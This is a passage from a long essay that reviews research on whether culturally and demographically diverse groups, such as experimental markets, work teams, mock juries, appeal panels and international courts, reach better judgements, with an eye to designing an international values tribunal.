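The surveys cover ordinary people, but governments choose judges for international courts from a much narrower group. The International Court of Justice has fifteen judges, no two of whom may be nationals of the same state. Its statute requires them to be qualified for the highest judicial offices in their own countries or to be recognised experts in international law. The International Criminal Court requires its judges to have experience in law and to be fluent in English or French. These requirements are sensible for a court and admit people from every continent, but they exclude nearly everyone who isn't a senior lawyer.

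Selection like this resembles Page's example of a company that recruits from a single university. The International Monetary Fund's staff, whose doctorates are mostly North American, are another case. Page makes a similar point about the United States Army, which has a wide mix of identities at every rank but little variation in age within a rank. Senior judges may also be close in age, because it takes decades to become one.

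It is less clear how much a shared education makes people's values more alike. Jackson and Medvedev cite an analysis finding that more educated people worldwide tend to be culturally closer to the United States. If so, a panel of highly educated people from many countries may have more similar values than those countries' populations do. But the effect could be small compared with the largest national differences. In Hanel and colleagues' data, the most educated people scored only 1.4 points higher than the least educated on the scale of sexual and personal morality. Even if education moved a Pakistani judge's views that far towards the Dutch average, they would still be more than three points away from it. This comparison is rough, because the education figures combine all 60 countries, and studying law abroad may change people more than ordinary schooling does.

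Professional training probably affects how judges work more than what they value. Two judges who studied at the same law school may look for the same precedents, ask witnesses similar questions and distrust the same kinds of evidence. They may still disagree about blasphemy or euthanasia because they grew up with different religions. A tribunal of such judges would have much value diversity on some questions but little cognitive diversity, the reverse of what the Hong–Page theorem requires.

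### Choosing for differences in thinking

Nationality is still useful where it brings knowledge of a custom, but a lawyer from the capital may know little about a custom that survives only in remote villages. An organiser who wants this knowledge should ask candidates about it instead of assuming it from their nationality. Work, class and religion may matter as much as country. For example, a nurse and a judge from the same town may notice different things about a marriage custom.

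Like the consulting firm that Page describes, an organiser could also test candidates for differences in thinking. The organiser could describe a practice and ask each candidate what they would want to find out before ruling on it. For an arranged marriage, one candidate might ask whether the bride can refuse, another who controls the couple's money, and another whether a wife who leaves can keep her children. The organiser could choose people whose questions differ, without first deciding what the right verdict is. If nine candidates from nine countries all asked the same questions, replacing some of them with people who ask different ones would probably increase the tribunal's cognitive diversity more than adding someone from a tenth country.

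## Experiments and meta-analyses on demographically diverse groups

Researchers can test the effect of demographic diversity directly by giving mixed and uniform groups the same task and comparing their scores. One well-known experiment found a large advantage for ethnically mixed groups, but the average advantage across hundreds of studies of work teams is close to zero.

### Averaging separate guesses

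De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, tested whether the average of guesses people make separately, without meeting, is more accurate when the people come from different social groups. They ran seven survey studies, with nine tasks in all according to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018). In some tasks, people predicted the points in a football game between rival teams or the votes for presidential candidates. The researchers formed mixed and uniform crowds of eight and averaged the answers in each. The mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a very small margin.

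De Oliveira and Nisbett identified three conditions for a small mixed crowd to do better than a uniform one. Social identity must predict people's guesses, its effect must be at least moderate, and the groups' average guesses must fall on opposite sides of the truth. The table shows why all three matter, assuming that guesses within each group have a standard deviation of 20. A uniform crowd has eight people from one group, and a mixed crowd has four from each.

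| First group's average | Second group's average | Typical error, uniform crowd | Typical error, mixed crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 too high | 10 too low | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| 2 too high | 2 too low | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 10 too high | 6 too high | 10.9 | 10.7 |

People from Chicago and people from small towns tend to err in opposite directions when they guess the population of Milwaukee, so a group that includes both guesses more accurately. The seven surveys suggest that real tasks rarely meet all three conditions.

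Most people expect more from diversity than this. In *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, the same two researchers asked people whether mixed or uniform crowds had been more accurate. Majorities wrongly chose the mixed crowds: 58% for a political question, 56% for a sports question and 84% for a question about attendance at a festival concert. The researchers also asked people to imagine how each social group had answered, then analyzed these imagined answers as if they were real. Although people had exaggerated the differences between the groups, mixing still made almost no difference for politics and sport, but it reduced the error by about a quarter for the concert.

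Uniform groups may also cope with shared bias better than expected. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* reports that the accuracy of crowds is robust to partisan bias, although one might expect people who exchange views only within their own party to become more biased and less accurate.

Differences in thinking have a clearer benefit. In three experiments, *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found that crowds combining intuitive and analytical judgements were more accurate than crowds using only one kind. Two of the experiments examined why, and found that intuitive and analytical judges' errors were less correlated than those of judges who thought in the same way. In the third, the combined crowds beat purely analytical ones even though analytical judges were individually more accurate than intuitive ones. This is good evidence that cognitive diversity can improve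 estimates, and an organiser could get that diversity without recruiting anyone from a different background.

### Ethnic diversity and price bubbles

In a market, people influence one another without talking. *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014) is a study of bubbles, in which traders push prices well above what an asset is worth. The researchers ran 30 experimental markets in Southeast Asia and North America, with six traders in each. They randomly assigned traders to two kinds of market. In 16 markets, everyone belonged to the locally dominant ethnicity, and the other 14 included at least one person from an ethnic minority.

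The traders saw one another in a waiting room and then went to separate cubicles. Each received all the information needed to calculate what the stocks were worth, and took a pricing test. They then traded for real money over ten rounds. Their screens showed every bid, offer and sale, but not who had made it.

Prices fitted the true values 58% better in the diverse markets than in the uniform ones. On a measure where 1 is a perfect fit, diverse markets scored about 0.30 higher in Southeast Asia and 0.28 higher in North America. Traders in both kinds of market had done equally well on the test beforehand. Trading then improved average accuracy in the diverse markets and reduced it in the uniform ones. When bubbles burst, prices also fell less in the diverse markets.

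Levine and colleagues think people trust the decisions of their own ethnic group too readily. In ethnically uniform markets, traders were more likely to accept offers, especially inflated ones. This fits the explanation, but they inferred trust from behaviour and didn't measure it. They also report that traders' errors were more correlated in uniform markets. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference has a p-value of nearly 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

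In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma is inclined to believe the conclusion on theoretical grounds but finds the experiment unimpressive. His main complaint is that all the uniform markets consisted of the dominant ethnicity. Without markets made up entirely of one minority, it is hard to tell whether mixing improved the prices or whether minority traders were more careful. Levine and colleagues say majority traders also priced more accurately in diverse markets. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out the other, since one careful trader can change the prices everyone else sees.

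If Levine and colleagues are right, demographic diversity can improve judgement because a minority member's presence makes everybody more careful, even if that member thinks like the others and has no special knowledge or skill. An organiser would then have a reason to mix backgrounds that doesn't depend on the first step in the argument for a diverse tribunal, that people from different backgrounds think differently.

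### Collective intelligence and the proportion of women

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether the same is true of groups by giving 192 groups of three to five people a variety of tasks. A single factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for 43–44% of the variation in performance across the tasks, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025).

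This factor also predicted how groups did on a further task. Collective intelligence had a correlation of 0.52 with success at computerised checkers and 0.28 with success at architectural design, so it explained about 27% and 8% of the variation in success, respectively. The average intelligence of the members explained only about 2% of the variation in collective intelligence.

Groups had higher collective intelligence when their members were better at reading emotions, when they shared speaking time more equally, and when more of them were women. The ability to read emotions statistically accounted for the effect of having more women.

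This result doesn't show that mixing the sexes helps, because the proportion of women is highest in a group without men. Peter, Michinov and colleagues (2021) tested mixtures more directly in *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking*. They randomly formed 711 groups of three or four French vocational students and gave each group ten minutes to list new uses for a cardboard or metal box. All-female groups produced more ideas than all-male groups and groups with a lone man or woman, but not significantly more than groups of two men and two women.

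Peter and colleagues suggest that a lone man or woman makes the difference between the sexes more noticeable and so divides the group. In Levine's experiment, a single minority trader was enough for a market to count as diverse, and the diverse markets did better. The results may differ because the traders were anonymous, while the students could see who had suggested each idea. A tribunal's members will know who is speaking, so a single member from a minority may not bring the benefit that Levine found.

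Critics have questioned several of Woolley's findings. Many people score near the maximum on the test of reading emotions, which makes it hard to tell them apart. *Interaction among participants in a collective intelligence experiment* mentions a meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) in which critics cast doubt on the general factor itself. In *High-performing teams* (2024), none of Woolley's three predictors correlated significantly with group performance. But that analysis covered only 29 groups, so a correlation had to reach about 0.37 to be significant. The correlation for reading emotions was 0.27, which neither confirms nor refutes the original finding.

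*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed far more data, from 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group collaborated predicted this factor best, followed by the members' individual skill and the group's composition. The proportion of women still mattered, again because of the ability to read others. This larger dataset outweighs a null result from 29 groups, but Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check.

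Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed data from the same number of studies, people and groups and found that the general factor has three components, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence* puts more weight on ability and confidence than on social sensitivity, at least for pairs working on well-structured tasks.

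The practical lesson for a tribunal is more about choosing members who understand others well and having the chair share out speaking time than about balancing the sexes.

### Teams at work

The largest body of evidence concerns teams in real organisations. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) searched in thirteen languages and combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. Their study was a registered report, meaning they committed to an analysis plan before collecting the data.

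Wallrich and colleagues separated demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity. Most results on demographic diversity concerned sex or age, and only 9% concerned race or ethnicity. Job-related diversity mostly meant differences in members' roles and how long they had served. Cognitive diversity covered education, personality, intelligence and values, so it mixes value diversity with some rough signs of how people think.

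The table's fourth column converts their averages into the chance that a team in the more diverse half is also in the better-performing half, assuming that diversity and performance both follow bell curves. If the two were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

| Kind of diversity | Average correlation | Share of variation explained | Chance of above-median performance | Range expected to hold 80% of true correlations |
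| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic | 0.014 | 0.02% | 50.4% | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 0.04% | 50.6% | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 0.18% | 51.3% | −0.15 to 0.23 |

All three averages are statistically significant, but they are far below 0.1, the smallest correlation that Wallrich and colleagues considered substantial. Even the demographic average may be too high, because significant negative correlations between demographic diversity and performance were published only about a third as often as the researchers would expect without publication bias.

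Among the separate traits, diversity of sex and diversity of nationality each had a small positive correlation with performance. The researchers found no significant correlation for age, ethnicity or personal values. They suggest that diversity of nationality helps because people from different countries know different things. The nationality result is mildly encouraging for an international tribunal, but that correlation was also well below 0.1.

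An earlier meta-analysis of multicultural teams, by Stahl and colleagues (2010), found a similar result. The correlation between cultural diversity and overall performance was −0.02, which was not significant. The correlation with creativity was 0.16, or about 2.6% of the variation in creativity. Wallrich and colleagues also found a stronger relationship for creative work, but only for cognitive and job-related diversity. Cultural differences may therefore help a tribunal think of more possible rules, though this doesn't mean it will choose a better one.

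### When diversity matters more

Wallrich and colleagues tested whether the kind of team or task changed the results:

- On complex tasks, job-related and cognitive diversity had more positive correlations with performance. Demographic diversity did not.
- In research and development teams, the average correlation for all kinds of diversity was 0.058, compared with 0.020 elsewhere. Even the higher figure explains only about 0.3% of the variation.
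- In countries where people accept large differences in power, diversity had a less positive relationship with performance. Wallrich and colleagues think sharing authority within a team may give different perspectives more room.
- In more collectivist countries, cognitive diversity had a less positive relationship with performance.
- It made no significant difference how closely members had to work together. How long a team had existed mattered little. The researchers had expected diversity's relationship with performance to become more positive over the years, but it did not.

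They couldn't test two conditions that seem particularly relevant to a tribunal, whether the organisation values diversity and whether members feel safe to speak up. Too few of the original studies had measured them.

The averages are small, but the last column of the table includes correlations of about 0.2 in either direction. A team in the more diverse half has a 56% chance of being in the better-performing half if the correlation is 0.2, and a 44% chance if it is −0.2. None of the conditions that the researchers had planned to test explained even 5% of the variation between results, so they give an organiser little help in predicting whether diversity will go with better or worse performance.

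It is also unclear how much of that variation comes from the setting. Only 1.7% of it was between samples of teams, while 91.7% was between the effects that researchers measured. The results therefore seem to depend more on which kinds of diversity and performance researchers compare than on which teams they study.

The average result may not hold for very diverse teams. Top management teams supplied 43% of the data, and few of them are likely to be as mixed as nine people from nine cultures. If most teams in a study are only slightly mixed, we can learn little from it about very mixed ones. Some researchers think moderate diversity works best, with worse performance at both extremes. But only one of the 33 English-language reports that looked for a nonlinear relationship correctly tested whether performance falls once diversity passes a certain point.

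Correlations also can't establish that diversity caused the results. A profitable company may find it easier to recruit people from many backgrounds, or a struggling one may bring in outsiders to rescue it. Random assignment, as in Levine's markets, avoids this problem.

### How diversity might help and hinder

There are two main explanations of how diversity could help. One is that members know different things and exchange, discuss and combine what they know, which psychologists call "information elaboration". The other is that people in a mixed group check one another's claims more carefully and conform less.

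Diversity could also do harm. People may divide their group into "us" and "them", which psychologists call social categorisation, and then trust each other less. They may also misunderstand one another or find it harder to combine their ideas.

In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams. They expected demographic diversity to increase both information elaboration and social categorisation, with opposite effects on performance. They found more social categorisation, but no support for the expected gain in elaboration. A 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues found that teams with more varied personalities, values and cultures had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worse teamwork (−0.13). Yet the correlation with performance was only −0.01, so either these problems did little damage or something else made up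 for them.

The evidence for more careful thinking comes mainly from experiments. Levine and colleagues cite one in which students who expected to join a racially mixed discussion read the material more thoroughly beforehand. That experiment measured preparation directly, before anyone in the group had contributed a new idea. In the market experiment, by contrast, researchers measured which offers traders accepted but had to infer why.

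The market experiment also fits more than one explanation. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* interprets trading as a form of information elaboration, in which traders can learn from each bid what someone else thinks an asset is worth and take this into account. Levine and colleagues put more weight on scrutiny, because every trader already had the information needed to price the stocks. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could independently vary what traders know and whom they expect to trade with.

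The same friction may help a market but harm a team. A suspicious trader can refuse a bad offer without having to persuade the others or preserve good relations with them. Levine and colleagues accept that friction can cause conflict and complicate collective decisions. This difference between markets and teams may partly explain why their experiment found such a large benefit when the average for work teams is close to zero.

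A tribunal could try to get the benefit of scrutiny before the friction begins by having its members read the evidence knowing that they will meet colleagues from other backgrounds, and write separate assessments before any discussion. Discussion would still be worthwhile. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017), a review of research on small groups, reports that open discussion without time pressure has worked very well. It lets people judge the evidence behind an opinion instead of relying on the speaker's status or confidence.

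The members of a demographically mixed tribunal would be poor judges of whether the mix had worked. Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation between demographic diversity and performance of 0.025 on objective measures, slightly higher than the 0.014 for all measures. People's ratings tended to be less favourable to demographically diverse teams than objective results were. The difference is small, but it matters for a tribunal because nobody has an objective measure of its verdicts. If its meetings were unpleasant, its members might conclude that it had judged badly even when it hadn't.

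### From prices to values

In all these studies, someone could score the answers. A stock in Levine's experiment had a true value that any careful trader could calculate, and a football game has a final score. Even where companies are harder to compare, their owners usually agree that higher profits are better. Bang and Frith say their review mostly concerns groups that agree on the problem to solve.

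Parts of a tribunal's work are like this. Suppose a report says that 4% of the women in a closed community want to leave, but a table in the appendix gives 40%. If people check claims more carefully in mixed company, a mixed tribunal is more likely to notice the mistake. Having both intuitive and analytical thinkers may also help the tribunal estimate how many people a custom harms.

But the members may all accept that 40% want to leave and still disagree about whether the community's way of life is abhorrent. In that case, there is no known value for their opinions to approach, whereas stock prices can approach a stock's true value.

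Scrutiny could change the balance between the tribunal's two possible errors. Diverse markets did better partly because traders refused inflated offers, and the main danger in a bubble is paying too much. Suspicious tribunal members might refuse to believe that an unfamiliar custom is harmless, or refuse to believe a witness who calls it cruel. The market experiment doesn't show which would happen more often.

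An experimenter could test the factual part of a panel's work by planting errors in case files, some that make a practice look worse than it is and others that make it look better. If mixed panels caught more errors of both kinds than uniform panels did, that would be good evidence that they judge the facts better. If they caught only the errors that made a practice look better, they might just be more suspicious of it.

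## Mixed juries, judicial panels and groups that judge moral questions

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, came close to this experiment with mock juries, although the jurors made the errors themselves. He counted the facts and mistakes that came up when racially mixed and all-white juries discussed the same trial. Other researchers have studied real juries, appeal judges and small groups debating moral dilemmas. This work is closer to a value tribunal's job than research on stock prices is, but most of it records only which way the verdicts moved.

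### Mock juries in Michigan

Sommers recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them while they were on jury duty, and formed 29 juries of six. Fifteen had four white and two Black members, and fourteen were all white. Within those limits, Sommers assigned people to juries at random. Every jury watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man for sexual assault. The two victims, both white, could not identify the attacker's face. Semen and hair from the scene were consistent with the defendant's but not definite matches.

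Each juror voted privately, and the juries then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. Coders watched recordings of the discussions and checked them against a list of 46 facts about the case.

| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of discussion | 51 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Facts discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |
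| Race-related topics raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The mixed juries made about five errors per hour of discussion, and the all-white juries about eleven.

White jurors accounted for much of the difference. Those on mixed juries brought up an average of 5.3 new facts each and made 0.7 errors, compared with 4.3 facts and 1.2 errors for those on all-white juries. Black jurors brought up 4.7 facts each, so the mixed juries' advantage didn't come mainly from Black members noticing things that everyone else had missed. As in the experimental markets, being in a mixed group seems to have made the majority more careful.

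Mixed juries were also more willing to discuss racism. Someone mentioned it in five of the all-white juries, and each time another juror objected that it was irrelevant. It came up in nine mixed juries, and a juror raised that objection in only two of them.

Sommers therefore measured thoroughness and accuracy about the evidence, and a tribunal needs both. But the study is small, and some of the differences only just reached statistical significance. The coders could also see which juries were mixed, though they didn't know what Sommers expected to find.

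The benefit may also depend on the case. Sommers suggests that white jurors paid closer attention because they wanted to avoid prejudice, but didn't measure this motive directly. If that is the reason, the effect might be weaker with a white defendant, or among people who don't mind seeming prejudiced. For example, a tribunal member who openly despises a sect may not read the evidence more carefully just because a member of the sect is in the room.

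### A changed verdict and a better one

Before discussing the case, 51% of white jurors on all-white juries privately voted guilty, compared with 34% of white jurors on mixed juries and 23% of Black jurors. Sommers couldn't usefully compare the final verdicts, because only one jury, an all-white one, convicted. Eight mixed juries acquitted and seven failed to agree, while nine all-white juries acquitted and four failed to agree.

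These votes don't show that sitting with Black jurors improved white jurors' judgement. In mixed groups, white jurors were more likely to judge correctly if the evidence didn't prove the defendant's guilt, but less likely to if it did. Sommers acknowledges that people who are trying hard to be fair sometimes overcorrect.

The experiment also showed that votes can change without any sign of better thinking. Before the trial, half the juries answered questions about racism in the legal system and their own possible biases. These questions reduced guilty votes from 47% to 34%, but had no reliable effect on how many facts the juries discussed or how many errors they made. Mixing the juries changed both the votes and the quality of the discussion, but an organiser who looked only at the votes would have thought the two measures worked equally well.

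Researchers can look for bias without knowing who is guilty by keeping the evidence the same and changing the defendant. This tests even-handedness, meaning whether people treat similar cases alike. In earlier experiments, Sommers and the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth found that white mock jurors judged a Black defendant more harshly than a white one, except when the trial itself raised racial issues. Race has no bearing on whether such a defendant is guilty, so some of those judgements must have been mistaken.

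The earlier experiments suggest that mixing the juries in 2006 more likely reduced a bias than created one. But the 2006 trial had no version with a white defendant, so it can't confirm this.

### Jury pools in Florida

In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), the economists Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson tested whether juries were even-handed in more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. Lawyers help choose the jury, so its membership isn't random. The researchers therefore compared jury pools, the larger groups from which lawyers select, whose membership on a given day is largely random. About 40% of the pools had no Black members.

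| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

The strength of the evidence against a defendant doesn't depend on who turns up for jury duty. So if the gap in conviction rates between Black and white defendants changes with the racial makeup of the jury pool, race must be affecting some verdicts. Anwar and colleagues could show this without knowing whether any particular defendant was guilty.

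It is harder to tell which pools produced the biased verdicts. Equal conviction rates are fair if the cases against Black and white defendants are equally strong. If prosecutors had stronger evidence against Black defendants, some gap would be justified, and the pools that showed no gap might be the biased ones. The experiments by Sommers and Ellsworth point towards bias in the all-white pools.

The pools with Black members convicted fewer Black defendants but more white ones, so they weren't simply more lenient. If half of all defendants were Black, the overall conviction rate would have been 73.5% with all-white pools and 72% with mixed ones. The mixed pools seem to have been more even-handed, but the figures don't show whether they convicted fewer innocent people.

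Many of the mixed pools had only one or two Black members, and lawyers could remove them before the trial. Even then, the pool can influence who sits on the jury, because lawyers have a limited number of challenges and using one on a Black candidate leaves fewer for everyone else. The result is therefore useful evidence about how to recruit jurors, but weaker evidence about what happens when people of different races deliberate together.

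### Women on appeal panels

A tribunal's members would resemble judges more than jurors, since they would apply disputed principles to one case after another. In the US federal appeals courts, panels of three judges decide cases by majority vote. The courts assign judges to panels nearly at random, so researchers can study how judges vote alongside different colleagues.

Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, studied how a judge's sex affects rulings in 13 areas of law, including abortion, the death penalty and environmental regulation. The women on these courts were more liberal on average than the men, so a simple comparison would have confused the effect of sex with that of ideology. The researchers therefore matched votes by male and female judges who were similar in ideology, seniority and other respects, in cases where the lower court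 had ruled the same way.

In 12 of the 13 areas of law, the study found no reliable difference between male and female judges, or between men who sat with a woman and men who didn't. The exception was sex discrimination in employment. Women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to vote for the person claiming discrimination, and men were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so if a woman was on the panel.

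Testing 13 areas at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 49% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent. The difference between men's and women's own votes could be a false positive, since it was barely significant after matching and one of the four analyses didn't find it. The evidence for an effect on male colleagues is much stronger, because that effect was about four times its standard error in all four analyses. By the same researchers' count, which Stanford Law School cites, about a third of some 30 earlier studies had found differences between male and female judges.

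Boyd and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that women have information or experience that helps their colleagues in discrimination cases. If so, the men's votes may have become better informed. But they inferred this from the kinds of cases in which votes changed, because they couldn't observe the judges' discussions. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the lack of an effect in sexual harassment cases, where women would presumably have relevant experience too. A later study with more harassment cases did find differences between male and female judges.

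Boyd and colleagues measured the direction of judges' votes, not whether the votes were correct. A male judge who votes for the claimant after a woman joins the panel counts the same whether he would otherwise have wrongly rejected a good claim or rightly rejected a bad one.

### Black judges and affirmative action

Kastellec (2013), in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, found a larger effect in cases about affirmative action. He collected 182 published decisions from 1971 to 2008 on whether race-based programmes in hiring, university admissions and similar areas were constitutional. Panels without a Black judge upheld the programme in 53% of cases, while those with at least one upheld it in 90%.

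Nearly all the mixed panels had only one Black judge, whom the other two could have outvoted, but they tended to vote with that judge. Judges who weren't Black supported the programme 81% of the time when they sat with a Black colleague and 53% when they didn't. After allowing for party and other differences, Kastellec estimates that a Black colleague raised their support by about 20 percentage points.

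The sample includes only 30 mixed panels and 18 Black judges. Published decisions may also be unrepresentative. *How policy influence varies with race and gender in the US courts* (2021), which covers nearly all decisions that ended appeals between 2002 and 2012, suggests that judges were willing to compromise on outcomes but less willing to publish an opinion afterwards. If mixed panels more often left their compromises unpublished, Kastellec's sample would miss cases in which the Black judge gave way.

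Kastellec considers three ways in which a Black judge might influence colleagues:

- **Deliberation.** The judge may offer arguments or information that the others lack.
- **Votes.** The others may go along with the judge's vote because dissent is costly.
- **Presence.** The others may approach the case differently just because the judge is there. Justice Antonin Scalia said that Thurgood Marshall, the first Black member of the Supreme Court, "could be a persuasive force just by sitting there".

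These explanations have different implications for a tribunal, because new information and closer attention can improve a verdict, while going along with a colleague to avoid a quarrel changes it without improving anybody's judgement. Kastellec has some indirect evidence that votes aren't the main mechanism, but he can't conclusively separate the three.

The effect doesn't extend to every ethnic minority. Hispanic judges were not significantly more likely than white judges to support affirmative action, and they didn't change their white colleagues' votes. Hu's *Broadening Diversity on the Bench* reports a wider effect. Across all cases, a panel with at least one woman or Black judge is more likely to reach a liberal decision, though the effect disappears in some of them. Hu found no significant effect of judges' sex or race on their own votes. If there really is none, their colleagues can't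 just be copying a distinctive vote, but the differences may have been too small to detect.

Suppose the raw figures held for 100 similar programmes, and the mixed panels upheld all 53 that the other panels would have upheld, plus 37 more. If wrongly upholding a programme is as bad as wrongly striking one down, the mixed panels judged better only if more than half of those 37 should have been upheld. We can't tell from the voting records whether that was so.

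Higher courts' rulings don't provide a stable answer either. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld a race-conscious admissions policy at the University of Michigan's law school, but in 2023 it ruled against such policies at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A judge who always voted to uphold these policies would look right by the 2003 ruling and wrong by the 2023 one.

How often higher courts overturn a judge may also be a biased measure of that judge's errors. *Is Justice Really Blind* found that higher courts overturned Black judges' decisions more often than white judges' decisions. The gap was no larger when the reviewing court was more conservative, and civil rights cases didn't account for it. The cause is unclear, but the reviewing courts may have treated the judges unequally. If so, counting reversals as errors would include the reviewing courts' bias in the measure.

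### An international court

The European Court of Human Rights may be the existing institution most like a value tribunal. It has one judge for each of its more than forty member states, and it decides whether their laws and practices violate human rights. When someone brings a case against a state, that state's judge normally takes part.

Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, used records of dissents to test whether international judges were impartial. He found no evidence that cultural or geopolitical biases systematically affected their rulings, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. Judges from formerly communist countries were more likely to find violations by their own and other formerly communist governments. Voeten thinks they wanted to correct a particular set of injustices, and they may also have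 known more about how those governments operated.

Judges on the same case see the same facts, so a researcher can test for even-handedness without knowing the right verdict, by checking whether the national judge votes differently from the rest. But a different vote doesn't prove bias, because the national judge may understand the country's law better.

A change in the judges' terms helps separate these explanations. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and could seek reappointment, which required their governments' support. They now serve a single nine-year term. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that judges wrote more separate opinions after the change. More of these opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it.

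Losing the chance of reappointment doesn't change what judges know about national law, so this shift suggests that career worries had affected what they wrote. The comparison is imperfect because the later judges were mostly different people hearing different cases. Still, a value tribunal could easily copy the reform, which would probably make members more independent of whoever appointed them and wouldn't require changing the mix of nationalities.

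Nationality also seems to be a poor guide to how these judges approach their work. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, an earlier study of the same court, Voeten found that the judges disagreed mainly about how actively the court should intervene. Neither their countries' legal cultures nor their countries' human rights records explained this disagreement, but governments keener on European integration tended to appoint more activist judges. Two judges from the same country might therefore differ greatly if different governments chose them.

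These findings are encouraging for anyone who fears that an international tribunal would split into cultural blocs. They don't show that a mixed court judges better than a uniform one, because Voeten had no single-nationality court for comparison. The judges are also a narrow group, as on other international courts, and all of them accepted a post at a human rights court.

### Groups debating moral dilemmas

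Courts and juries apply the law, but psychologists have also studied groups that judge moral questions directly. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) asked people to judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. In each dilemma, someone could benefit the most people by violating a moral principle, for example by sacrificing one person to save several.

The groups accepted such violations more often than their members did individually. However, according to the highlights in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), discussion didn't change people's individual judgements, and they agreed to group verdicts that they didn't necessarily accept themselves. A tribunal's unanimous ruling might likewise express a view that few of its members hold.

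Group members also felt less stress than individuals did. Keshmirian and colleagues think that sharing a decision reduces the discomfort of violating a moral norm. This could help when the discomfort would stop someone from making a necessary sacrifice, but it could do harm when the discomfort would make a tribunal notice that it is about to permit something terrible.

The experiment measured only a change of verdict. A utilitarian would call the change an improvement, while someone who thinks it is wrong to use one person to save others would say it made the verdicts worse. It's also unclear whether the groups reasoned in a more utilitarian way. As *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* explains, such dilemmas often require a choice between acting to produce the best outcome and respecting a moral norm by not acting. Groups might choose the utilitarian option more often just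 because people are more willing to act together than alone.

Discussion can also make a group more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In a Colorado experiment that David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie published in 2007, small groups discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and a climate treaty. Some groups came from Boulder, a liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Afterwards, the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private opinions. Members of the same group also disagreed less.

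If each issue has one right answer, the two cities' groups can't both have moved closer to it when they moved apart. Polarisation therefore gives us a reason to distrust growing confidence in a like-minded group, even if we don't know who is right. Including people who disagree could help, since they would bring arguments that the others hadn't heard. But the important difference between the Colorado groups was their political opinions, so a tribunal whose members came from nine countries but all shared Boulder's politics might polarise in much the same way.

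Schkade, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found a similar effect in an earlier study of mock juries. When jurors individually favoured a severe punishment, the jury tended to favour an even more severe one, and when they favoured a mild punishment, the jury tended to favour an even milder one. If a tribunal's members all found a custom slightly disturbing, discussion might lead them to condemn it without any new evidence of harm.

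Groups that start out divided can sometimes agree. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 3,000 people at live events to rate how acceptable controversial actions were. The participants then discussed their ratings in groups of three and tried to agree on one. Groups that succeeded often had members with extreme views but low confidence, and one member with a moderate view and high confidence. These confident moderates, whom the researchers call "confident grays", had the most influence on the group's rating.

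An organiser who wants a tribunal to reach decisions might therefore look for some confident moderates. But Navajas and colleagues measured agreement, which doesn't show that a decision is right, and a moderate position can be badly wrong. For example, if some members want to abolish slavery and others want to keep it, a confident moderate may persuade them all to keep it for another twenty years.

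A 2004 experiment by the education researcher Anthony Antonio and colleagues comes closer to testing a mixed tribunal. White students discussed either child labour or the death penalty in small groups, some of which included a Black student working with the researchers. Sommers reports that the white students in these mixed groups afterwards wrote essays that showed more complex thinking than essays by students in all-white groups. Students scored higher for recognising different perspectives and connecting them. This is some evidence of more thorough thinking about a moral question, but it doesn't show that the students reached better conclusions, since a complex essay could still defend child labour.

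None of these experiments compared culturally mixed groups with culturally uniform ones on a moral question, so none directly tested the central claim about a diverse tribunal. Antonio and colleagues changed the race of one group member, and the Colorado researchers compared two cities in the same state. Navajas and colleagues worked in two countries but didn't test whether groups that mixed people from both did better.

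### Even-handedness as a partial test

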